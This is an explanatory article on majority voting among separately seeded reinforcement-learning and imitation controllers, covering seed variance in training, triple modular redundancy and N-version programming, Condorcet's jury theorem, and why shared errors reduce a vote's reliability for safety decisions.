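# Majority voting among independently initialised controllers and its effect on the reliability of safety decisions

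## What does it mean for controllers to vote?

Majority voting combines the decisions of several controllers into one. Suppose a vehicle carries five driving programs that its developers trained separately, and all five receive the same camera image of the road ahead. Three output "brake" and two output "continue", so the vehicle brakes. The component that counts the votes, called the voter, only compares the five outputs and contains no knowledge of driving.

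Each of the five programs is a controller, or policy, which maps what it observes to an action or to a probability for each action. The state is the current situation (the road, the traffic, the vehicle's speed), and the action is the controller's response. Many controllers learn by reinforcement learning, which Song, Suganthan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Ensemble Reinforcement Learning* as a repeated exchange between a learner and its surroundings. An action changes the state and earns a reward, a number that scores the result, and training shifts the controller towards actions with a higher expected total reward. For the vehicle, the reward might be one point per metre of progress and minus a thousand for a collision. Other controllers learn by imitating recorded human demonstrations, and a vote can combine controllers of either kind.

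Training involves many random choices, including the neural network's starting weights, the order of the data, and the actions the learner tries out. The random seed is the number that fixes these choices. Five runs with separately drawn starting weights produce five independently initialised controllers. "Independently" describes only how the runs began. In practice, the finished controllers' mistakes are often not independent.

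An ensemble is a group of controllers with a rule for combining their outputs. When five controllers vote between two options, one option must get a majority, which is more than half the votes. If the options are braking and one other action, adding "steer left" and "steer right" might produce two votes for braking and one for each of the other three actions. Braking would then have a plurality, the most votes but fewer than half, and the designer must decide beforehand whether a plurality is enough to act on.

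### Why train five controllers instead of one

The same training procedure, run twice, can produce one controller that works and one that doesn't. In an early demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The groups differed significantly on a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016).

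The differences can be very large. With *SPIRE* (2024), a training method for long robot-manipulation tasks, four of five runs on a coffee-making task succeeded every time and one succeeded 40% of the time. The mean, 88%, matches none of the five controllers. On a three-piece assembly task, one run reached 22% and the other four at least 98%. On a tool-hanging task, one run scored 0%, another 6%, and the other three at least 82%. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) note in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that training results often cluster at two levels, one near where training started and one near where successful training ends. Explicit safety limits during training don't remove the problem. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), identically configured reruns on a simulated racing task could diverge substantially.

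This matters more because training scores are a poor guide for developers trying to pick out the good run. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) lists runs that share a task, network and update rule. Two of them had nearly equal success during training, 0.39 and 0.40, but scored 0.67 and 0.43 in evaluation. The run with the highest training score ranked sixth in evaluation.

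Simulation can also hide the difference. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm in simulation to insert a peg into a hole. Some runs learned to reorient the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. That works in the simulator but is prone to fail on a real arm, where it depends on precise timing and an accurate gripper. The team trained several controllers, added random noise to each one's actions, and kept the one that succeeded most often instead of having them vote. Success rate under noise correlated well with performance on the real robot.

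This problem affects some training methods more than others. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of controller by imitation and tested them on a physical arm that had to put a ball in a basket. Four SmolVLA controllers, trained on the same 50 demonstrations with different seeds, succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10 trials. Two Diffusion Policy controllers, trained on 100 demonstrations with different seeds, scored 6 and 0 out of 10, and the second scored 0 again when retested. Cowling found no detectable effect of the seed for the other two kinds, but moderate effects could easily have gone unnoticed, because each test had only ten trials and the same controller's score differed by 2 successes on average between two tests.

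A developer with a trustworthy test can train several controllers and keep the best, as Yin and colleagues did. Voting is attractive when no such test exists, or when the test cannot reproduce the dangerous situations. If four of five controllers work, the four should outvote the fifth without anyone having to identify it. The vote would have been closer in the tool-hanging runs, at three against two. Success rates are also a limited guide to how votes will turn out, because they measure performance on whole tasks, while controllers vote on single actions. A controller may choose sensibly at most steps even if it never finishes the task, and four controllers that usually finish it may all choose badly at the same step.

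### From triplicated circuits to trained controllers

Engineers used voting in hardware long before they applied it to neural networks. The standard form in hardware is triple modular redundancy. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) developed it from an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann. Three identical modules receive the same input, and a voting circuit (von Neumann's "majority organ") passes on the value that at least two of them produce. Because each output is either 0 or 1, three modules always yield a majority, and one module can break without changing the result.

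Lyons and Vanderkulk assumed that the modules fail independently. Even then, triplication brings no gain if a single module works less than half the time, so the placement of the votes mattered to them. In their example, a computer must run for as long as its average time to failure, which an unprotected machine does about 37% of the time. Triplicating this computer as one block would therefore make it less reliable. Dividing it into 60 modules and triplicating each raises the calculated reliability to 95%, because the voters correct an error in one module before it reaches the next. Voters can also fail, so the design triplicates them too. With voters that are 99.9% reliable, reaching 95% takes 67 modules.

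Three copies of a circuit protect against random breakdowns because such breakdowns have separate causes. A component that wears out in one copy does not affect the other two. A design mistake, however, is present in every copy from the start, and the same input triggers it in all of them. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that a program that has failed once on a particular input will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the fault. Three copies of the program will therefore fail together, and the voter will report unanimous agreement.

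The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, is a well-known example. The launcher carried two units for measuring its position and attitude, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. According to ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report*, the rocket lost all guidance and attitude information 37 seconds after the start of main engine ignition, because of specification and design errors in that software. The standby unit could not take over because it had failed from the same error. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several redundant parts fail at once. Adding a third identical unit and a voter would not have helped, because none of the units would have produced a correct output.

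Since copying a program also copies its mistakes, an alternative is to write the program several times. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the idea to 1834, when Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended giving the same computation to separate computers, preferably using different methods. Avizienis began developing it systematically at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1975, first calling it "redundant programming" and later N-version programming. Several teams write programs to one specification, and a decision algorithm looks for a consensus among the outputs. The teams are not allowed to talk to one another. They send written questions to a coordinating team and, where practical, use different algorithms, programming languages and tools. The method rests on what Avizienis called a conjecture, that independent work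 would make identical faults in two versions much less likely. This is a weaker claim than that the versions fail independently, which Littlewood and colleagues report later evidence did not support.

The same reasoning applies to neural networks. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) considers two networks whose outputs must match. If the networks are identical, a mismatch can reveal only a random hardware error, such as radiation flipping a bit in memory. If they differ, a mismatch can also expose a systematic error, but with just two networks there is no way to tell which one is wrong, so the system has to return "undecided". In Avizienis's scheme, a disagreement between two versions leads to either a safe shutdown or a separate recovery procedure. Adding a third voter makes it possible to continue operating after a disagreement.

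*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) counts training one architecture from different initialisations as a way to get the diversity that N-version programming gets from separate teams. Researchers still use the older term "N-version", for instance in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026), which proposes ways to measure the reliability of several object detectors working together. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024), the controllers in an ensemble vote on moves in Atari video games.

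Changing the seed is much cheaper than hiring a second team, but it makes the programs much less different from one another. The five driving programs have different weights, but they may share their training data, network design and reward. If the reward contains a mistake (say, the collision penalty leaves out cyclists), all five will have it, just as three copies of a circuit have the same wiring error. Controllers that differ only in seed therefore differ more than copies do, but less than separately written programs. Experiments are needed to measure how far they are from being copies.

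### Three things a vote could improve

A claim that voting makes controllers "more reliable" can refer to three different quantities.

- Average performance is the mean score, or mean success rate, over many episodes.
- Spread between training runs is how much the result changes when the developer trains everything again with new seeds.
- The rate of rare dangerous decisions is how often the system does something like continuing towards a pedestrian.

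Chan and colleagues make a similar separation in their measurements. They measure typical performance by the median, and spread by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the runs, which ignores the extremes. For the worst results they use conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the results within the worst fraction α of cases, such as the worst 5%. They applied these measures to five algorithms for continuous control and four for Atari games, and the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses the same distinction for controllers that defend computer networks, with one measure for consistency across training runs and another for the worst episodes of a finished controller.

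Ensembles can also change the average reward and its spread by very different amounts. Pochelu, Petiton and Conche (2022), in *Distributed Ensembles of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Electricity Control*, combined four controllers for electric motors and small power grids by averaging their outputs instead of counting votes. They report a 46% gain in reward and a 3.6-fold gain in reproducibility, figures that match the medians of four different settings. In one setting, the reward hardly changed (a factor of 0.98), while the spread relative to the mean shrank by a factor of 4.2. In another, the reward rose 19-fold and the relative spread got slightly worse. Measuring only the reward or only the spread would therefore have missed the ensemble's benefit in one of these two settings.

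The number of rare dangerous decisions can change differently from both, as in this invented example with the five driving programs. Suppose each program brakes needlessly in 200 of 10,000 test scenes, and never more than two do so in the same scene. Suppose also that ten of the scenes contain a pedestrian in fog, and that three of the programs continue towards the pedestrian in all ten. The vote removes every needless stop, so total errors fall from an average of 206 per program to 10 for the group. But the group continues towards the pedestrian in all 10 scenes, whereas a program picked at random would do so in 6 on average. If only two programs had the flaw, the vote would reduce these dangerous decisions from an average of 4 to none. Either change would be hard to notice in a mean over 10,000 scenes.

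Low spread between groups does not protect against a mistake that most controllers make. If a developer trains five new programs and most of them again miss the pedestrian in fog, the second group will behave just like the first, and that agreement will raise the measured reproducibility.

The training objective adds to the problem because reinforcement learning maximises an expected total, so a very rare accident counts for little unless its penalty is enormous. Conditional value at risk averages only the worst scores, but a one-in-10,000 event is still a small part of the worst 5%. Measuring how often a group makes dangerous decisions requires defining those decisions and counting them.

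Checking a controller against a safety engineering target may take a large number of test episodes. Littlewood and colleagues cite a requirement for flight-control software in civil aircraft that engineers usually interpret as a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency had a much less strict target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Even for that target, a few hundred test episodes could not distinguish a controller that meets it from one that fails ten times as often.

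## Why do controllers trained alike choose different actions?

A random seed fixes the starting weights, the order of the data and the exploratory actions, and changing any of these can lead training to a different controller. A trained controller may also pick its actions partly at random, so it can choose different actions in the same situation. Voting over repeated picks from one controller is quite different from voting over separately trained controllers.

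### Starting weights and the order of the data

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of numbers. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how badly the outputs fit the training target. Many settings of the weights give a low loss. Some are equivalent, since swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. Others fit the training data about equally well but behave differently on new inputs. Because their losses are so similar, which one training reaches depends on the random starting weights.

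Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained image classifiers, networks that assign a photograph to one of several classes, from different starting weights while keeping the design the same. The runs reached similar accuracy, but their predictions differed much more than those of successive snapshots from a single run. The researchers also tried to get variety by altering one trained network, for example by switching off random neurons or shifting the weights in a random direction. The altered copies predicted much as the original did, even when their weights had moved far. In another test, the researchers linked two separately trained networks by a path of intermediate weight settings. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the path while the predictions changed. Two controllers with equal test scores may therefore vote differently.

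A tiny difference at the start of training is enough to make controllers choose different actions. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network, changed as little as one weight in the copy, and trained both with all other randomness fixed. If they made the change early in training, the two networks reliably ended in separate solutions, meaning that a blend of their weights performed worse than either network. The same change later in training did not separate them. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), ordinary ensembles, which vary both the starting weights and the data order, also reliably reach separate solutions. Networks in separate solutions could still give the same answers, so how often their predictions differ is better evidence about voting. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), pairs of short runs that differed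 in one slightly altered starting weight disagreed on 7.0–7.5% of predictions.

A network trains on small batches of data, and each batch changes its weights, so a different batch order takes the weights along a different path. Fort and colleagues found that starting weights mattered more than data order, and that order mattered more when each training step was larger. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), however, cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that all sources of randomness have similar effects.

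The results in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* suggest why the sources of randomness in training are hard to rank. The experiments varied the starting weights, the data order and the random alterations applied to training images. In runs that passed through the data once, varying all three gave a standard deviation of 1.33 percentage points in test accuracy. Varying only one still produced 60–75% of that variance. The three shares total at least 180%, whereas they would total 100% if the effects simply added up. Apparently any one source is enough to make the runs diverge, and the others then add little.

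Two controllers trained with the same seed can still differ, because it is difficult to remove every source of randomness from training. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), five runs with all training randomness fixed gave identical predictions on an ordinary processor (CPU). On a graphics processor (GPU), which developers normally use for training, the weights diverged within 100 steps and the final predictions differed significantly.

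### How exploration separates the runs

A controller trained by reinforcement learning produces its own training data, because each action affects what it observes next. An image classifier, by contrast, is trained on the same photographs whatever it predicts. Suppose two otherwise identical driving programs make different random choices at the first amber light, so that one brakes and the other continues. The first learns something about stopping, and the second learns something about crossing junctions. Their next updates differ, so they are more likely to choose differently at the second light, which makes their experience differ further.

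Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called this a cascading effect and studied it on the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Their learner began by moving entirely at random and still made one move in ten at random after the first million frames. They first made training exactly repeatable, then added one source of randomness at a time: exploratory moves, starting weights, the sampling of past experience, the graphics processor's arithmetic, or chance events in the game. Each test used five networks. A single source could change performance substantially when everything else was held fixed.

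The seed can have a larger effect than the reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives, with three runs for each. On a behavioural measure called the dependence gap, results varied more between runs than between objectives. One objective gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so the measured effect changed sign between seeds.

Differences in experience also lead to different ways of doing a task well. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers on 18 simulated movement tasks with ten seeds each. Controllers trained with standard methods earned high rewards, but their action probabilities differed greatly between runs. On a task that rewards a simulated cheetah for running, one controller started with a small hop, another with a walk, and a third with a medium hop followed by a larger jump. Although none of these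 is a mistake, a vote that selects the hopping controller's action at one step and the walking controller's at the next could produce a movement that none of the three had learned.

Developers can also train several controllers on the same pool of experience, which saves data but may reduce performance when the group is diverse. In *Continuous Control with Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients*, Januszewski, Olko and colleagues (2021) trained groups of five this way. Each controller had an actor, the network that chooses the action, and critics, networks that estimate future reward and so guide the actor's training. Giving all five actors the same starting weights made little difference, except on a simulated humanoid. Giving them a single shared critic severely reduced performance. The team measured rewards, not how often the actors agreed, but suspected that actors trained against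 one critic become very similar. If they do, separately initialised actors with a common critic would make poor voters, because an error in the critic would affect the training of all of them.

### Retraining is not resampling

A controller that outputs probabilities can either always take its most likely action or draw an action at random from those probabilities. Repeated random draws can give different votes with almost no extra computation, but these votes all come from the same controller and shouldn't be counted as extra voters.

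Suppose a pedestrian is ahead, and a controller gives braking a probability of 0.45 and continuing 0.55. A single draw selects braking 45% of the time. The majority of three draws selects it 43% of the time, the majority of 101 draws about 16%, and the majority of 1,001 draws less than 0.1%. As the number of draws grows, the majority converges on the controller's most likely action, which here is to continue. Voting removes the sampling noise, which was the only reason the vehicle ever braked, but doesn't correct the controller's mistake. If the controller had given braking a probability of 0.95, the majority of three draws would have selected it 99.3% of the time. Resampling helps when the most likely action is the right one. Retraining produces a new controller, whose most likely action may be different. Asking one language model the same question repeatedly is also resampling.

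With several separately trained controllers, the designer still has to decide how each one casts its vote. Let N be the number of controllers and πᵢ(a|s) the probability that controller i gives to action a in state s. If every controller votes for its likeliest action, the share of votes for a is

(1/N) Σᵢ 1[a = argmax πᵢ(·|s)]

Here argmax picks the likeliest action, and 1[…] equals one if the statement in the brackets is true and zero otherwise. If every controller draws its vote at random, the share changes from one vote to the next, and its expected value is

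(1/N) Σᵢ πᵢ(a|s)

which is the average of the probabilities. The first formula ignores how strongly each controller favours its choice, and the second takes it into account.

Controllers that vote for their likeliest action can reach the opposite decision from controllers that draw their votes at random from their own probabilities. Take three controllers that brake with probability 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95. If each votes for its likeliest action, two vote to continue and the vehicle never brakes. If each draws one random vote, all three vote to brake 19% of the time and exactly two do so 48% of the time, so the vehicle brakes 67% of the time. If each drew hundreds of random votes, the share for braking would settle near the mean probability of 0.62 and the vehicle would almost always brake.

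That is an improvement if the third controller has detected a real pedestrian, because its confidence should then count. If it is reacting to a shadow, the most-likely-action vote was correct. Another disadvantage of random votes for safety work is that the same scene can produce braking in one test and continuing in the next.

### Robots that differ only in their seed

Seeds also matter in simulated games, but robot experiments show more clearly what kind of behaviour they change. In the peg-insertion work of Yin and colleagues, controllers trained from some seeds learned to drop the peg and regrasp it. The reward allowed this habit. It rewarded success, moving the peg towards its goal and keeping the gripper near the peg, and it penalised abrupt or unsafe motion, but no term concerned how the robot should turn the peg. If three of five controllers had learned the habit, a majority vote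 taken above the hole would have made the robot drop the peg.

In Cowling's ball-and-basket study, the seed sets most of the starting weights for the ACT and Diffusion Policy controllers, although every copy begins with the same pretrained image encoder. SmolVLA and π0.5 start from pretrained models, so the seed changes only the sampling order and the noise during training. Copies of these pretrained controllers might therefore behave more alike. Cowling detected no seed effect for two types of controller, including π0.5, but the π0.5 result rests on only two seeds.

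Four SmolVLA copies, trained on 200 demonstrations with different seeds, failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 trials. In the trials where the arm did move, their success rates were no longer distinguishable, though there were few such trials. The human operator typically waited 2.8 seconds before moving in the demonstrations, and the seed seems mainly to have determined how strongly each controller learned to wait.

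Diffusion Policy had new starting weights for each seed but learned from the same demonstrations. Ten of its controllers, trained on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, failed to start moving in 106 of 110 trials. After Cowling cut the initial pause from the demonstrations and retrained, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 trials. Two later controllers, trained on the uncut demonstrations with an extra weight-averaging step, also did better, starting in 12 of 20 trials. But a vote among the original ten would hardly ever have moved the arm. Their different starting weights did not protect them from the flaw in their shared data. The SmolVLA copies had the same starting weights, yet the flaw affected some more than others.

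When Cowling retested some controllers on the same ball positions, 40 of 120 outcomes changed. About 44 would have changed if position had made no difference and each trial had succeeded at random at the controller's average rate. A single trial at each position is therefore weak evidence of which positions a controller can handle, or of whether two controllers fail at the same ones.

In the recordings, the accuracy of the first grasp differed detectably between seeds in only one of 20 comparisons. The seeds differed more in whether the arm started (SmolVLA) and whether it recovered after a missed grasp (Diffusion Policy). With 100 demonstrations, both Diffusion Policy seeds usually missed at first, but one later reached the ball in 7 of 10 trials and the other in 2 of 20. Controllers of this kind could agree through most of a task and differ at a few decisive moments.

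### Voters fine-tuned from one base model

Many developers now fine-tune a large pretrained model, called the base, instead of training from random weights. Fine-tuning means training the base further on their own task. Fine-tuning five copies takes less computation than training five controllers from scratch, but the copies start out much more alike.

Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, so a small disturbance is much less likely to make two copies of a pretrained network reach different solutions. However, stability varied greatly between tasks, and further pretraining made some language models less stable. Larger disturbances could still separate the copies, and the team suggests using them deliberately to make ensembles more diverse.

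Fine-tuning often leaves part of the base model unchanged. In the version of π0.5 that worked on Cowling's robot arm, fine-tuning updated 16.7% of the weights and left the part that processes images and language frozen. Controllers fine-tuned this way from the same base therefore process camera images through the same network. If that network fails to detect a pedestrian, all the voters base their decisions on the same faulty information, whatever their seeds.

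Controllers fine-tuned from the same base model may also perform alike until the task changes. In *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots*, Jetti, Khayyat and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to plan for a four-legged robot that can walk and push objects. The planner solved 109 of 120 scenes in which the robot had to push an obstacle aside to reach its goal, and results were consistent across training runs. The researchers then tested a type of task missing from the training data, in which the robot had to push one object away, walk to another and push that one to a target. The planner chose the intended sequence of skills in 24 of 30 scenes, while two other versions of it did so in 16 and 20. The test was small, but it suggests that agreement on familiar tasks is weak evidence of agreement on unfamiliar ones.

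### Measuring how much the voters differ

The simplest measure of diversity is the rate of disagreement, the fraction of inputs on which two controllers choose different actions. Weak controllers disagree more simply because they make more mistakes, so Fort and colleagues divided the rate by the error rate. They also worked out how often two classifiers would disagree if their predictions were uncorrelated. With accuracies a and b and C classes, the rate is

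a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − b)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

Two classifiers disagree when exactly one is right, or when both are wrong but give different answers. If their predictions were independent and their errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, two classifiers with 90% accuracy and ten classes would disagree on 18.9% of inputs. The separately trained networks in the experiments disagreed less than the same calculation predicts for them, so their predictions were correlated despite their separate initialisations.

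For a larger group, the entropy of the votes measures how evenly they are spread. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of votes for each action. With five controllers, a unanimous vote has an entropy of zero, a four-to-one split 0.72, and a three-to-two split 0.97. Entropy does not depend on whether the majority votes to brake or to continue, or on whether that choice is right, so a group that is unanimously wrong also scores zero.

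Other measures compare action probabilities. A common one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)), which is zero if two controllers give every action the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. Fort and colleagues used a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, to compare networks on photographs of house numbers, which were absent from the training data. The divergence was 0.384 between separately initialised networks, 0.153 between snapshots of one training run, and 0.034 to 0.155 between altered copies of one network. Hussing and colleagues averaged the divergence between pairs of controllers over the states they visit. A rare state, such as a pedestrian in fog, has little influence on such an average.

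Divergence is also only loosely related to whether two controllers vote the same way. If one brakes with probability 0.49 and the other with probability 0.51, their divergence is only 0.0008, but they vote differently because their most likely actions are opposite. Controllers that brake with probability 0.51 and 0.99 cast the same vote despite a divergence of 1.57.

Developers want repeated runs to behave predictably, so Hussing and colleagues developed a training method that cut divergence about a hundredfold without lowering the reward. A group of controllers trained this way would be easier to reproduce, but its members would have less chance of correcting one another.

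The reliability of a safety vote depends on the overlap of failures, which is how often controllers make dangerous choices in the same situations. If two controllers choosing between two actions are wrong at rates e₁ and e₂ and disagree at rate d, both are wrong at rate (e₁ + e₂ − d)/2. Two controllers that each err 10% of the time and disagree 18% of the time fail together in 1% of cases, as expected if their errors were independent. If they disagree only 10% of the time, they fail together in 5% of cases. The formula fails with three or more actions, because both controllers can be wrong in different ways. The tester then has to count the scenes in which more than half the controllers choose a dangerous action. Disagreement, entropy and divergence are easier to compute because they need only the controllers' outputs, but they don't measure whether the controllers were right.

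In the planner results from Jetti and colleagues, the three versions chose a wrong sequence in 6, 14 and 10 of 30 scenes. The reliability of a majority vote among them would depend on how often they failed in the same scene. If they all faced the same scenes and their failures never coincided, at least two of the three would be right every time. If their failures did coincide, at least two could be wrong in as many as 15 scenes.

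## How much can a vote gain, and how much do shared errors take back?

A vote corrects a mistake only if most of the voters avoid it. The oldest result on the subject assumes that voters err independently, and under that assumption voting is extremely effective. Later work allows for shared errors, which can remove much of the benefit.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a group decides better than one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his conditions in modern form. The voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and independently of the others. With an odd number of voters, the probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

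For controllers, a vote is wrong if the chosen action would be dangerous in the current state. Let e = 1 − p be the error rate of each controller. A group of n errs when more than half of its members do, which happens with probability

Σ C(n, k) eᵏ (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

where C(n, k) counts the ways of picking which k voters are wrong. Take three controllers that each err 10% of the time. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and all three with probability 0.001, so the group errs 2.8% of the time. Five such controllers err 0.86% of the time.

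Under the same formula, adding voters makes the majority less reliable if each voter is usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time, a vote of five is right 32% of the time, and the vote of a very large group is almost never right.

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) explains the effect of group size by adding voters two at a time. Two new voters can change the result only when the existing majority is a single vote. They correct a wrong decision if both are right, and overturn a right one if both are wrong. Corrections are p/e times as common as new errors, where p is each voter's chance of being right and e is the chance of being wrong. At 10% error, there are nine corrections for every new error. At 60% error, there are two corrections for every three new errors, so each added pair makes the group less reliable.

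Adding voters reduces mistakes very slowly when each voter's error rate is close to one half. Nine independent voters with 10% error rates make fewer than one mistake in 1,000 majority decisions. For voters with 45% error rates, *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) uses a standard bound to estimate that about 1,400 are needed for the same reliability.

A majority vote can also be less reliable than its best controller alone if the other controllers are much worse. When a controller that errs 2% of the time votes with two that each err 20% of the time, the group errs 4.6% of the time, even if their errors are independent. This is mostly because the two weaker controllers outvote the better one. Training runs can easily differ this much, as the robot-manipulation runs with SPIRE did.

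### Why separately built versions still fail together

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's conditions to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a common cause, such as shared evidence, can make voters' errors coincide even if the voters don't influence one another. For example, fog can blur the camera images of five driving programs that exchange no messages.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this into a formula for programs written by separate teams. They treated each team's program as a random draw from the population of programs that programmers might write to one specification, and defined θ(x) as the share of that population that fails on input x. Controllers that differ only in their seed fit this model well, because choosing a seed at random is a random draw from the population of controllers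 that the training procedure can produce. For these controllers, θ(x) is the fraction of seeds whose controller chooses a dangerous action in state x.

Now draw two versions separately and give both the same input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². At a fixed input, then, their failures are independent. In use, however, the input varies, and the overall probability of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over the inputs, weighted by how often they occur. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

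P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ]² is the probability that both versions would fail on an input if their failures were independent. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Two versions built without any contact will therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others.

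This holds on average over many pairs, but a particular pair may happen to fail on entirely different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues add that developers can rarely estimate θ(x) for a new program, because they would need many separately written versions. Estimating it is easier for controllers, because a developer can train controllers from a hundred seeds and count how many fail in a given test scene.

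### Why five voters can do worse than three

Suppose a training procedure produces controllers for which 95% of states are easy and 5% are hard. Each controller errs with probability 2% in an easy state and 80% in a hard one, perhaps one with a pedestrian in fog. A single controller then errs 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 80% = 5.9% of the time.

In this example, each controller errs with probability 2% in the 95% of states that are easy and 80% in the 5% that are hard. If errors were independent, two controllers would fail together in 0.35% of states. They actually do so in 3.2%, because E[θ²] = 0.95 × 0.02² + 0.05 × 0.8² = 0.032, where θ is the probability that a controller errs in a given state. Once one controller has erred, the chance that the state is hard rises from 5% to 68%, so the second errs with probability 55%.

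A larger group's error is the average of the errors the binomial formula gives for easy and for hard states. The expected numbers of mistakes over 10,000 decisions are as follows.

| Voters | In easy states | In hard states | Total | Total if errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 190 | 400 | 590 | 590 |
| 3 | 11 | 448 | 459 | 100 |
| 5 | 1 | 471 | 472 | 19 |
| 7 | 0 | 483 | 483 | 4 |
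| Very many | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

A majority vote of three errs 4.6% of the time, compared with the 1.0% expected if the voters' errors were independent. With five voters the rate is 4.7%, and with a very large group it is 5.0%. Each voter is nearly always right in easy states but right only 20% of the time in hard ones, so by Condorcet's theorem adding voters makes the majority more accurate in easy states and less accurate in hard ones. Going from one voter to three removes 179 mistakes in easy states and adds 48 in hard ones, so the total falls. Going from three to five adds another 23 in hard states, and the total rises because only 11 mistakes remain in easy ones.

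A very large group gets every hard state wrong and every easy state right, so its error rate equals the share of hard states. If more than one in eleven states were hard, a very large group would do worse than a single controller. Three voters would do better than one until about 16% of states were hard.

Eckhardt and Lee found a condition under which a group of any odd size is, on average, at least as good as one version. The share of versions that fail on an input must be no more likely to lie a given distance above one half than the same distance below it. For instance, inputs on which 80% of versions fail must be no more common than inputs on which 20% fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later jury theorem with a similar condition, under which larger groups are never worse than smaller ones but remain fallible. The group above breaks the condition, since there are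 states in which 80% of its controllers fail but none in which 20% fail. Three voters still beat one, so a vote can help even when the condition is not met.

Eckhardt and Lee also constructed a case in which the probability of failure is lowest with seven versions and rises as more are added. In another, 60% of versions fail on a small set of inputs and every version handles the rest. Even a vote among three versions is harmful here, because it fails on the difficult inputs 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single version.

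Their most favourable case has no input on which more than 10% of versions fail. A single version fails about twice in 10,000 inputs, and a group of five fails about a hundred times less often. If versions failed independently, the group would fail more than 100,000 times less often than a single version. To get below one failure in a billion, the designers would need 17 versions instead of five. Shared difficulty makes voting less efficient in this case, but voting never makes the system less reliable than a single version, because most versions succeed on any given input.

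Whether a developer has the favourable case or the harmful one depends on the few states in which most controllers err, and the average error rate gives little information about those states. Defining the states more narrowly does not help either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, including more of the common causes in the description of a case makes independence more plausible, but it also picks out misleading cases in which voters are usually wrong.

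### Building the voters in different ways

A new seed draws another controller from the same population, with the same hard states. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods. If method A has difficulty θ_A(x) and method B has difficulty θ_B(x), then a version from each will fail together with probability

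E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike the variance it replaces, the covariance can be negative. It is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other.

In the running example, suppose that a second training method also finds 5% of states hard, but a different 5%. For example, the first method's controllers might rely on a camera and fail in fog, while the second's rely on radar and miss pedestrians standing beside metal barriers. One controller of each kind would fail together in 0.20% of states, less than the 0.35% expected if their errors were independent. With three methods and three non-overlapping sets of hard states, a majority vote would err 0.58% of the time instead of 4.6%, even though no individual controller has improved.

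Negative correlation does occur in real programs. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes pairs of faults in nuclear-reactor protection software where one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so the two never caused a failure together. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system in advance. They expect the covariance to be positive in most cases, but smaller than the variance from using one method twice.

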